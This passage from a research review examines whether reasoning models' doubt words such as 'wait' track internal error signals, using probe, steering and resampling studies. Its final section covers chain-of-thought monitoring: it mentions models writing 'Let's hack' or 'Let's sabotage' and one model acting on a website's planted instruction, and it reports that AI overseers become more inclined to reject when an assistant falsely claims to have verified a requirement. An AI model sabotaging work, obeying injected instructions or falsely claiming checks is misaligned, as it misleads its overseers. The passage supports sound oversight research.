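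Bulut then trained probes specifically to separate successful from failed traces of the same problem. Their average AUROC never exceeded 0.56, although the signal was strong in three problems where the model seldom failed. In two of these, the failed traces were much shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered with little reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a more positive result in models that run the same layers repeatedly. Across questions, early activations added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. So early signals about a particular attempt probably exist but may be much weaker than the usual AUROC suggests.

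Yuan and colleagues did compare traces of the same problem, using the probe that reads the end of the trace. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and kept only those problems with both right and wrong answers. The table shows how much higher the average error score was for wrong traces than for right ones, first on the probe's scale from 0 to 1 and then in standard deviations (d).

| Model | Gap in error score | d | Problems kept |
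|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.69 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.63 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.05 | 0.13 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | not given | −0.30 | 14 |

Their text gives a d between 0.55 and 0.83, which doesn't match the 0.13 for the 14-billion-parameter model. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The 3-billion-parameter model's probe therefore seems to contain some information about the particular trace, but far less than 0.953 suggests.

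The control failed for the distilled R1 model, the only one in the study trained to write long reasoning traces. Its wrong traces received slightly lower error scores than its right ones, a difference well within chance (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems. Fourteen problems are too few to rule out a signal, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had only 13 and showed one of the larger effects. The study therefore provides no good evidence of trace-level error awareness in the kind of model that writes "wait" most often.

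Some of the other results could reflect detection. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap between the scores of right and wrong traces was largest at the first step, as one would expect from a prediction, but in the 7-billion-parameter model it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace. That growth could come from errors accumulating in the text or from increasing uncertainty in an attempt that was going badly.

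In one printed example, the model correctly worked out that 52 cows give 260 litres of milk a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. At the end of that trace, the probe gave an error score of 0.932. The activations may well have responded to the 30, but a single score for the whole trace can't show this. Changing the 30 to 7 and checking whether the score falls would test it.

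### Probing for an error at a particular step

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) ran a test of this kind using 500 multi-step arithmetic problems. They planted errors in the earlier answers, such as a number that was off by one or ten times too large, and the probe had to tell the correct version of a problem from the faulty one. Because the question is the same in both versions, the probe can't succeed by detecting difficulty.

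The probes separated the versions with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model settings, and scored above 0.91 on a kind of error missing from their training data. Four of the settings used models without extended reasoning, which wrote no hedging language. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B hedged in only 1–2% of its responses. If the probes are really picking up a response to errors, then the models detect errors without marking them in their text, which is the combination hardest to establish from text.

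The probe may be detecting a superficial difference between faulty and correct answers that the different kinds of error share. Most of the signal appeared between the input and the first layer, which leaves very little computation for checking a sum. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that properties such as digits, units and length vary with the label. The experimenters also wrote the errors, so the probe might be responding to surprising text.

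The same probes could not predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. A probe can therefore also detect an error without predicting its effect on the answer, though the test was weak. A case counted as a failure only if the model solved the correct version of the problem and got the faulty one wrong, and the models solved only 13–31% of the correct versions. The comparison group also included problems that the model got wrong in both versions.

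*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) comes closer to showing how a model could detect its own mistakes. In simple addition problems, probes could read both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer from its activations, even when the two differed. In the seating problem, the activations would contain both 398 and 408. Probes trained to predict whether the model's sum was correct were over 90% accurate and also worked on word problems that needed only addition. The model made these errors itself, so the results avoid the problem of planted text. However, they don't show that the model compares the two numbers or that the comparison would make it write "wait".

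The wrong step is harder to identify outside arithmetic. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that only 32.9% of failed traces contained a false equation that could be located. In the rest, every equation was true. In one trace, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never called for, and calculated everything else correctly. There is no reason to expect a probe trained on false equations to respond to such a trace.

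To avoid judging individual steps, Subhnil and colleagues restarted each failed trace from many points and looked for the step after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. In ten runs, a probe trained to find this step from the 4-billion-parameter model's activations never beat a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the trace. They suspect the labels were too noisy, because each used only 4 to 16 continuations per point. The steps were also at least 400 tokens long, far too long to show what prompted a particular "wait". In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final answers did predict a lower chance of success at the critical step than at other steps in similar positions, so the activations may contain some local information.

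Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, had more success locating the first wrong step. Their method beat other probes on the kind of data it was trained on. But the version that can run without labels did not transfer reliably to other models and datasets, so using it as a general error detector would be risky.

A convincing step-level probe would need labels for individual steps and a control for each of the main alternatives.

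| What a high score might reflect | Control |
|---|---|
| A hard problem | Compare correct and wrong steps on the same problem |
| A late position in the trace | Compare steps at similar positions |
| Surprising text | Match the steps for probability under the model |
| Clues in the wording | Compare with a strong text classifier that also sees the question |
| A quirk of planted errors | Test on errors the model made itself |

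The probe would also have to read the activations after the error but before any marker. If it read them after "wait", it could appear accurate just by recognising the word. Researchers could then test whether a marker is more likely when the probe's score is higher, among steps of equal difficulty and surprise. None of these studies does all of this.

### When the model settles on an answer

Boppana and colleagues looked at the markers themselves. Their probe predicts which answer the model will eventually choose, right or wrong, so it tracks changes in the answer the model is likely to give instead of errors. They compared the probe with two other methods at each point in the trace. In forced answering, they cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately. In text monitoring, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace so far and judged which answer the model was leaning towards, or said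 it was too early to tell.

Predicting the answer required a more complex probe than Yuan's. A linear probe that read a single token was 31.9% accurate on four-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, reached 88.0%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, but this control proves little because no classifier can predict random labels for questions it hasn't seen.

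On MMLU, the probe and forced answering could often predict DeepSeek-R1's final choice from the very start of the trace, well before the monitor could. The monitor caught up as the model wrote out its reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved at almost the same rate. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters, showed a similar but smaller difference between the two tests. The early lead on MMLU arose partly because the monitor was told not to solve the question itself. But the lead also shows that a model can write as if it were still deciding when its answer is already predictable.

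On MMLU, R1's markers were about twice as common in less confident responses (4.5% of steps against 2.0%), and so were GPT-OSS's (9.6% against 5.3%). The probe's confidence stayed high from beginning to end in 215 of R1's 522 responses.

The abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong. R1's overall rate was 3.8%, which implies that highly confident responses contained about 28% of all steps and roughly 15% of the markers. If the markers in those responses come from habit and routine checking, the same background rate could account for nearly half of R1's markers in the less confident responses too. The two groups of responses also come from different questions, so difficulty probably explains part of the gap.

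### Markers close to a change of mind

A marker prompted by a detected error should come after the internal change. If the model checks out of habit, as model B does, the marker should come first, and any change of mind should follow the check. Boppana and colleagues looked for both patterns. They counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% from one step to the next, then searched the following ten steps for a marker.

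For R1 on MMLU, reconsideration markers were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, which fits detection. The pattern did not hold on GPQA, and markers did little to predict later shifts on either test. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, markers followed 59% of shifts and appeared in 35% of stretches without one. On GPQA, they were less common after shifts. Elsewhere, the researchers say GPT-OSS's markers tend to come before shifts, which would fit habitual checking better. Changing the length of the stretch or the size of the shift altered the results substantially, and the researchers conclude that there is no simple local relationship between markers and shifts.

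This is weaker evidence against error detection than it may seem, because a model could notice and correct a small slip without changing its preferred answer, and this probe would not detect the correction. That is especially likely with multiple-choice questions, where many slips don't affect which option looks best.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, measured confidence at the points where three 32-billion-parameter models could have stopped. After each answer proposal, they added a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then compared the rating with whether the model had stopped there or continued in the original trace. The correlation was only 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a trace. Because models stop only once per trace, even a perfect relationship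 could not have produced a within-trace correlation above about 0.57, so 0.22 is stronger than it looks, though it still leaves most of the decision unexplained.

The relationship looks much stronger over whole traces. Hwang and colleagues found that a model was more confident in its answer when it gave words such as "therefore" more probability relative to words such as "wait". The correlation was 0.99 for R1-32B, but the published values suggest that this figure comes from averages for about half a dozen confidence levels, which hide most of the variation between individual traces.

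At the scale of a whole response, often thousands of tokens, these results favour general uncertainty among the three possible causes of a marker. Habit or routine checking probably explains many of the markers in responses that are confident throughout. Within a few steps of a marker, none of the three causes has clear support. Sun's probes make error detection plausible at that scale, at least in arithmetic, but they were not used to predict when a model would write "wait".

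## Changing the internal state to see whether doubt follows

Probes leave open whether a model uses the signals they read. Steering can test whether those signals affect markers.

### How researchers find a direction

To steer a model, the researcher first needs a direction v. The usual method of finding one is the difference in means. The researcher collects activations h from a set of tokens where the behaviour of interest occurs (D₊) and from a comparison set (D₋), and subtracts the averages:

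v = (average of h over D₊) − (average of h over D₋).

Suppose a network had only two activations per token, averaging (3, 1) just before "wait" and (1, 1) elsewhere. The difference between these averages, v, is (2, 0). Steering with h′ = h + αv and α = 0.5 changes activations of (1, 4) to (2, 4), which moves the first number towards its usual value before "wait" and leaves the second unchanged. A negative α moves the first number the other way.

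The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones, so v depends heavily on the comparison set. If "wait" mostly follows full stops or mostly occurs in hard problems, v will partly represent full stops or difficulty.

### Turning backtracking up and down

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied this method to three models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on R1's traces. GPT-4o labelled the passages where a model abandoned its approach for another. The researchers averaged the activations at the start of those passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over all their data to get a direction for backtracking. On 50 new tasks, adding this direction to the activations increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced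 it.

Because the averages include the opening words of the passages, the direction may partly represent words such as "wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using earlier tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter R1 model, the most effective direction came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The model's internal state therefore contained something relevant to backtracking well before the marker word.

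Ward and colleagues also ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the R1 model's base model, and calculated a direction from its activations. Adding this direction to the R1 model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding either this direction or the R1 model's own direction to the base model had no such effect. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning repurposed something the base model already represented.

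When the researchers translated the base model's direction directly into scores for output tokens, it did not significantly boost "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did boost these words, but were less effective for steering. The base model's direction therefore seems to represent something that later layers of the R1 model turn into a marker such as "wait".

It is not clear what that something is. The direction was present in activations throughout the traces, and its strength did not cleanly match the places where the model backtracked. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several signals that work together. Adding random noise also produced more uses of "wait" in otherwise coherent text, though far fewer than adding the direction did. Any unusual internal state may be enough to prompt the word, so steering experiments need a random change of the same size as a control.

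Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter comparison in *From Emergence to Control*. They compared the token just before each "wait", often a full stop, with identical tokens not followed by reflection within 100 tokens. This prevents the direction from merely representing the ends of sentences. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Reflection reduced | Unchanged | Reflection increased |
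|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 1.5B | 83.2% (3,716) | 84.1% (4,755) | 87.4% (9,458) |
| R1, 7B | 91.2% (2,439) | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.5% (8,959) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not tested | 44.8% (1,294) | 56.8% (2,671) |

Longer responses probably don't explain the whole gain. When the researchers instead forced the smallest model to continue by adding "wait", it reached only 85.5% despite using 10,122 tokens. But the 7-billion-parameter R1 model used two and a half times as many tokens and gained 0.8 points, so most of its added reflection did not change the outcome.

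The direction helped Qwen2.5-7B even though that model had no training on reasoning traces, whereas Ward's direction had no effect on the base model. Vocabulary may explain part of the difference. Ward and colleagues counted only "wait" and "hmm", while Zhu and colleagues note that models without such training use other expressions, such as "reconsider".

### Features that come before "wait"

A difference in means combines everything that differs between two sets of tokens. Troitskii and colleagues instead split the activations of an 8-billion-parameter R1 model into 32,768 features. They estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if they set each feature to zero at the preceding token. They then examined the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

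Amplifying the features that make "wait" more likely often produced strings such as "wait wait wait", and reversing them made the word disappear. The researchers suspect that these features contribute to the word itself and may do little else. The features that make "wait" less likely were more varied. Some were active when the model returned to an earlier step, even though "wait" is the most familiar marker of such backtracking.

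These examples come from steering a single trace about three primes that add up to 100. The researchers also ran a broader test on 100 mathematics problems, 81 of which the model had originally solved. They amplified four features, one at a time, over the first 100 tokens. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 84% with three features that make "wait" less likely, but fell to 61% with one that makes it more likely. Amplifying any of the four made responses 21% to 45% longer. Pushing a model towards "wait" can evidently reduce accuracy, though we can't tell how often from one feature at one strength.

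### A direction from a guessing game

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a more general signal of whether a model's current approach is likely to succeed, and found one without using mathematics or backtracking. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. At some point the player discovers the rule and from then on follows it on the first attempt.

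The researchers had Qwen3-8B read these conversations and used its activations on the first paragraph after the discovery. They averaged the activations after the word or symbol that satisfied the rule, then subtracted the average from before it. With the dash rule, a paragraph might read "The train was late – so we walked home". The calculation would compare "so we walked home", where success is assured, with "The train was late", where it is still pending.

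The resulting direction separated the two parts of the paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95, even for new rules. Part of this separation could come from position, because the text after the dash always comes later, so the results in other subjects are more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated ten traces for each of 455 competition mathematics questions and measured how closely the activations pointed along the direction. They call this measure the model's internal value. Traces with at least one phrase such as "wait" or "actually" had lower values than other traces at similar positions, and the value dropped sharply just before the phrase.

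Steering towards high value reduced the share of traces with phrases of doubt, and steering towards low value increased it. Steering also changed how often the model answered "yes" when the researchers asked whether its answer was likely to be correct. The effect reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so steering didn't just change the model's general tendency to say "yes".

However, the value axis is a poor error detector. In a comparison of correct programs with altered versions, the axis separated the two best when the lines had been shuffled (a difference of 1.05 standard deviations) and next best when all the variables had single-letter names (0.69). It was worse at separating correct programs from ones with logical bugs or syntax errors. Renaming variables makes a program harder to read but not wrong, so an error detector should react more strongly to bugs than to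 new names.

Internal value can also rise for reasons unrelated to correctness. The researchers trained copies of the model to choose an arbitrary word, such as "keyboard", from lists. This raised the value at that word, and when the model had to use the word to name parts of a program, it wrote fewer explanatory comments. The axis looks more like a general measure of confidence than a measure of correctness, and training can attach that confidence to almost anything.

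### Why the timing looks clearer here

The drop just before a marker seems to conflict with the results of Boppana and colleagues, who found no consistent link between markers and nearby shifts in a model's preferred answer. The methods differ enough to explain this. The value axis might register a loss of confidence that an answer probe would miss because the preferred answer stays the same. Boppana and colleagues also counted only large shifts, whereas Jiang and colleagues averaged over many traces lined up at the marker, which can reveal a small drop even if many individual markers have none.

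The drop may also be part of how the model produces the word "wait". At the token just before it, the network is already predicting the next token, so some of the change could reflect that prediction rather than a reason for doubt. Comparing identical punctuation marks with and without a following "wait", as Zhu and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two.

The discrepancy could also come from differences in models and tasks. The value axis comes from an 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, whereas Boppana and colleagues studied much larger models answering multiple-choice questions. Applying both measures to the same traces would show how much of the discrepancy comes from the method.

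### Confidence and the decision to stop

Cheng and colleagues also used steering to study why models stop or continue after proposing an answer. In their three models, about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but those traces stated it 4.7 to 8.6 times on average, depending on the model. The abstract's figure of about eight proposals also includes traces with several answers. When a model continued after a proposal, the next word was a backtracking word such as "wait" or "but" 52% to 62% of the time.

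The researchers calculated two directions from the models' activations. The confidence direction is the difference between proposals the model gave high and low confidence, measured at the end of the sentence that asked for the rating. The commitment direction is the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. They added or subtracted each direction at a single token and measured the effect on the probability of a backtracking word and on stated confidence, which runs from 0 to 9. The ranges cover the three models.

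| Steering | Probability of a backtracking word | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards confidence | −0.22 to −0.34 | +0.9 to +1.2 |
| Away from confidence | +0.36 to +0.42 | −3.3 to −5.2 |
| Towards commitment | −0.24 to −0.38 | +0.3 to +0.6 |
| Away from commitment | +0.26 to +0.43 | −0.3 to −0.6 |

Both directions change the chance of a marker by similar amounts, but only the confidence direction has a large effect on stated confidence. Increases in the rating are hard to compare because many ratings were already close to 9. Decreases are easier to compare, and the confidence direction lowered the rating at least five times as much as the other direction did.

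This asymmetry makes sense if confidence is one influence on whether a model continues, while the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of words. When translated into output tokens, the negative side of the commitment direction corresponds to words such as "but" and "however". In one model, the positive side corresponds to the start of the marker that ends the trace, while the confidence direction corresponds to words such as "flawless" and "questionable". The two directions are almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

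Steering after an early proposal also changed the rest of the response. Steering towards confidence made it 1,323 tokens shorter on average, with 4.18 fewer proposals, while steering away from confidence added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it nearly constant.

Mildly steering models towards confidence from the start of a response shortened responses by 8% to 20% and reduced average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. The clearest loss was on AIME 2026, where one model's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or six fewer correct responses out of 120. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of that loss but saved fewer tokens. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence prevents useful reconsideration.

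Across all proposals, the correlation between stated confidence and stopping was 0.21 in correct traces but only 0.01 in incorrect ones. Some models stopped with a remark that they had already spent a lot of time on the problem. Cheng and colleagues also caution that a direction may have less effect when nobody intervenes than it does under steering.

### A direction from planted errors

The critique vector of Phan and colleagues comes closer to error detection because they built it from planted errors. The vector is the difference between the model's activations when it wrote a correct final answer after a trace that a planted error had made wrong and when it did so after a correct trace, computed using 1,000 grade-school problems. In the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, the vector corresponds to words such as "wait" and "however".

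They then asked models to find the first wrong step in finished solutions. Adding the vector raised the share of errors the models found by about 5 percentage points in one collection, and raised Qwen3-4B's share from 52% to 56% in another. Qwen3-4B also rejected more correct solutions, so part of its improvement may come from being more willing to report errors. A combined score for faulty and correct solutions also rose, but that could happen if a model that misses many errors becomes more willing to report them.

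The vector had a larger effect on recovery from planted errors. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer in 77% of cases without steering, in nearly 90% with the vector added, and in just over 50% with it subtracted. This is good evidence that the vector influences whether the model follows a corrupted trace.

But the vector may not represent error detection. The correct answer contradicts the trace in the first situation and agrees with it in the second, so the vector could represent the contradiction, or a tendency to disregard the trace and solve the problem afresh. Phan and colleagues show that activations also differ between recovered and unrecovered answers after corrupted traces. That difference doesn't establish error detection either, because recovered answers contradict the trace and unrecovered ones usually follow it.

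Without planted errors, the benefits were small. Across 16 combinations of model and test, adding the vector raised accuracy in seven, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two. Qwen3-4B improved from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K, but elsewhere the same study lists the model's normal GSM8K accuracy as 96%, so it is unclear what this gain means.

### Four attempts to use an error signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their failure probe to improve answers. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The table gives the main results. The starting accuracies differ because the tests used different problems.

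| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the error direction while the model writes | 53% → 56% at best | 60% → 64% at best |
| Choose the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62%, against 75% by majority vote | 70%, against 75% by majority vote |
| Ask the model to revise every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Mix in equal parts of activations from a correct trace | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

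The methods failed for different reasons, not all of which bear on whether the signal is causal. Choosing among 12 attempts at the same problem tests whether the probe can rank them, and doesn't alter the model. If the probe's scores mostly reflect how hard a problem is, it will rank the attempts poorly whatever role the signal plays in the model.

The revision experiment included a perfect trigger: the researchers asked for a revision only when the answer was actually wrong. The smaller model's accuracy still rose only from 60% to 61%, so it repaired one of its 40 wrong answers per 100 problems, or 2.5%. Even flawless error detection would have helped very little, because the models rarely found the right answer on the second attempt.

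Mixing activations from two traces is a crude intervention. Activations also carry information about the current sentence, the position in the text and the next word, so the average of two may not correspond to any sensible continuation. The smaller model's total collapse shows that the mixture disrupted its writing, but not which information was responsible.

Subtracting the error direction is a better test. Yuan and colleagues used

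h′ = h − α(h · u)u,

where u is the error direction scaled to length 1. With α = 1, this removes the activations' whole component along u. With α = 8, it reverses the component and makes it seven times as large, which is no longer removal. Accuracy at α = 1 rose by 1 or 2 points, which is no clear effect. The formula might not have removed the whole signal, though. The probe learned its weights from rescaled activations, so the same weights may not point in the right direction in the original ones.

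One result doesn't fit the summary that every intervention failed. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems it solved only some of the time. All the percentages for this model in that experiment are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, which would make the gain only two problems. This is weak evidence of an improvement, but a test that small could also easily miss a real one.

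### Doubt without repair

These results are compatible with the successful steering experiments, because Jiang, Cheng and their colleagues mostly measured whether a model reconsiders, while Yuan and colleagues tested whether its answers improve. A signal can cause a model to reconsider without containing any information about the right answer. In the seating problem, lowering the model's confidence after 340 + 68 = 398 might make it write "wait" and add the numbers again, but the new sum will be right only if the model adds correctly this time.

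The effect of changing a model's internal state also depends on the kind of model. Ward and colleagues found that a direction can trigger markers in a reasoning model but not in its base model. An error signal might likewise influence markers only after training has connected it to a habit of reconsidering. Most of the models Yuan and colleagues studied had no special reasoning training. They measured accuracy and didn't test whether their error direction changed the number of markers in a reasoning model.

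### Separating confidence from error detection

These experiments show that confidence affects markers, but none shows that a marker depends on detecting an error. Confidence would also affect markers in model C, the imagined model that writes "wait" whenever a calculation is hard for it. Its confidence would fall before the word, and raising its confidence would remove the word, even if the calculation was correct.

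The missing experiment would combine steering with the paired test. The experimenter would first find a direction that separates wrong steps from correct ones of similar difficulty and surprise, using activations from before any marker. The next step is to remove that difference:

h′ = h − [(h − m) · u]u,

where u is the direction scaled to length 1 and m is the average activation after correct steps. Along this direction, a trace that contains 398 would now look like one that contains 408. The model would continue both versions many times, with and without the change.

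Checking whether hits fall by more percentage points than false alarms would not be enough. The first row of the table uses the rates for "wait" in OLMo-3 after RL-Zero, and the other two rows use hypothetical rates.

| Effect of the removal | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 74% | 25% | 1.29 | 0.01 |
| The model loses its error signal | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.66 |
| The model becomes less ready to express doubt | 36% | 5% | 1.29 | 1.01 |

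In the last row, hits fall by 38 points and false alarms by only 20, but the markers separate errors from correct steps as well as before (d′ is unchanged), so only the threshold has moved. A fall in d′ would be evidence that the model had lost information about errors. If neither rate changed, the markers might come from habit or from another signal that the experimenter had not removed.

The experimenter would need to remove the error signal at every token until the end of the window in which doubt markers are counted, because 398 stays in the text and the network could otherwise detect the error again at the next token. Removing a random direction of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. The reverse test would add the error signal after the correct 408. If the model then wrote "wait" and went back to check that calculation, the signal would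 be doing more than making it generally hesitant.

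## What an overseer may conclude from a trace

An overseer, whether a person or a program, usually has one trace and must decide whether to accept the result, check it or stop the model. How much the trace helps depends on what the overseer is looking for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes mistakes from unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Words of doubt are mainly relevant to mistakes, but the case for monitoring traces rests largely on catching the other two.

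### The case for reading traces

Korbak and colleagues describe a monitor as an automated system that reads a trace and flags suspicious behaviour, so that a developer can block, replace or review the response. They give two reasons to expect this to work. Models can't do some hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, and they tend to write it out even when they don't need to. The second reason is less dependable because training could weaken the tendency.

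Models may also write more candidly in their traces than in their answers, because training that rewards only the final result puts no direct pressure on the trace to look good. Models that misbehaved in tests have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their traces, and one wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to.

"Let's hack" is better evidence than "wait" because it names a kind of action, which the overseer can compare with what the model does next. A model also has to write out a sufficiently long plan in order to follow it, but it doesn't have to write down a doubt, since it can redo a sum without comment. The weak link between doubt words and errors therefore counts little against monitoring traces for intent.

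A reader can also spot mistakes in a trace that contains no words of doubt. In the seating problem, the faulty trace contains 340 + 68 = 398, and anyone who repeats the addition will find the slip. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate traces for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models of the time scored highly on difficult tests. The faulty seating trace would also score well, with or without a "wait". Good scores are a reason to check the steps in a trace, but not to trust the model's comments on them. Emmons and colleagues caution that their method measures models' default behaviour and doesn't test models that try to evade a monitor.

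### Trusting an answer because the trace contains a check

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading a visible check can be. While solving a competition geometry problem, a model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and said it would check again. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The model eventually reached the right answer. The first check made no difference to its chance of doing so, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

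Du and colleagues measured this by resampling. Their main score for a step is its advantage:

advantage = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it).

They generally estimated each probability from 50 continuations. With that many, a rise from 52% to 94% is far too large to be chance.

They exaggerate slightly when they describe the two checks as indistinguishable from the text alone. The second check names a particular point, and specific checks may well be more useful on average. But an overseer who trusted the answer because the model had written "let me check again" would have relied on the check that achieved nothing.

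As with other resampling tests, a score of zero doesn't prove that a check was empty. If model B always repeats its addition, the check has almost no advantage, even though it corrects the slip every time.

Important steps were rare in the main experiments. In a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and its extended reasoning switched off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In responses that ended correctly, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were important more often than other types of step. They are therefore sensible places to look for a turning point, but their presence doesn't show that one occurred.

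A whole trace can also look like deliberation when something else has already settled the answer. Du and colleagues asked the same small model, now with extended reasoning, 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one important step. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of the responses contained such a step.

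### Trusting an answer because the trace shows no doubt

An overseer also cannot conclude that nothing went wrong because a trace expresses no doubt. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a zero-RL model, wrote "wait" only four times in Kou and colleagues' MATH-500 test but got 8.6% of its attempts wrong. With two or more attempts at each of the 500 problems, it must have given at least 86 wrong answers. At most four of those attempts can have contained the word, so an overseer who accepted every trace without a "wait" would have accepted nearly all the mistakes.

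The value of a missing marker depends on how often the model writes one when something is wrong and when nothing is:

likelihood ratio of a missing marker = (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

In OLMo-3 after RL-Zero, "wait" is absent from 26.3% of traces with a planted arithmetic error and 74.6% of traces without one. Its absence therefore cuts the odds of such an error to roughly a third (0.263/0.746, or about 0.35). If a model never writes "wait", the word is absent whether or not there is an error, so the ratio is 1 and its absence carries no information.

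This doesn't contradict Pandey's finding that traces without hedging were right 96.1% of the time. That figure averages over several models, most of which hedged often enough for the absence of hedging to be evidence that the answer was right. The good reasons to trust Open-Reasoner-Zero on similar problems come from its measured accuracy, not its tone.

### Readers make errors too

It is now typical to use one leading AI agent to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The reader of a trace is therefore often a language model, which makes errors of its own. In Kou and colleagues' audit of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, one such reader found the opposite trend to the one experts found. The table gives each reader's weighted estimate of the share of sentences that revised an earlier step, and includes a second judge model.

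| Reader | Base model | Late in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The two judges nevertheless agreed with the experts about equally well on individual sentences, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.71. The first judge got the trend wrong because it greatly overcounted revisions in the base model's text but not in the later text. A judge with a constant bias would still have shown the right trend.

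Sixty sentences are too few to establish the exact rates, and the 95% interval for the experts' later figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The experts also chose their labels through discussion, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed if they had worked separately.

A second experiment had a similar problem. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after correct steps and used the first judge to check whether the model then revised the step. At the end of OLMo-3's training, the judge flagged revisions about 15 percentage points more often after "Wait,". But in a sample that experts also labelled, the judge found only 26.8% of the revisions the experts identified. A program that searched for changed numbers was also unreliable, as another language model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes it flagged. Kou and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive.

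Judges also struggle to find the steps that matter. Du and colleagues asked several language models to rate the importance of each step, then trained further models, called critics, to do the same. Of the 0.5% of steps that the critics rated most important, 55–60% really were important in responses with a wrong answer, but only 8–16% in responses with a right one. The critics were tested on new responses to the kinds of mathematics problem they had trained on. The better score on wrong answers may be partly an artefact, because the important step in those responses is often the sentence that states the answer, which is easy to spot. An overseer also doesn't know in advance which responses are wrong.

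### How claims of checking affect AI overseers

A detailed account of careful checking might make an overseer too trusting. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) with five language models as overseers and 19 tasks, most of which involved choosing a restaurant that met several requirements. Each overseer saw the candidates, a set of customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which was either correct or broke exactly one requirement. Whenever the recommendation broke a requirement, one of the reviews revealed the violation.

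The researchers varied only the account of how the assistant had reached its choice, keeping the recommendation and the reviews the same. The account was either absent, short, detailed, or detailed with an added claim that the assistant had verified a particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, that claim was false. In one task, the assistant recommended an expensive restaurant to someone on a budget and claimed to have re-examined the evidence on price.

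The overseers rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations without any account and 100% with the most elaborate one. But they also rejected more correct recommendations, and the share rose from 39% to 60% when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones hardly changed, but they became more inclined to reject.

The effect was largest in three models with openly available weights. The table gives the share of correct recommendations they rejected.

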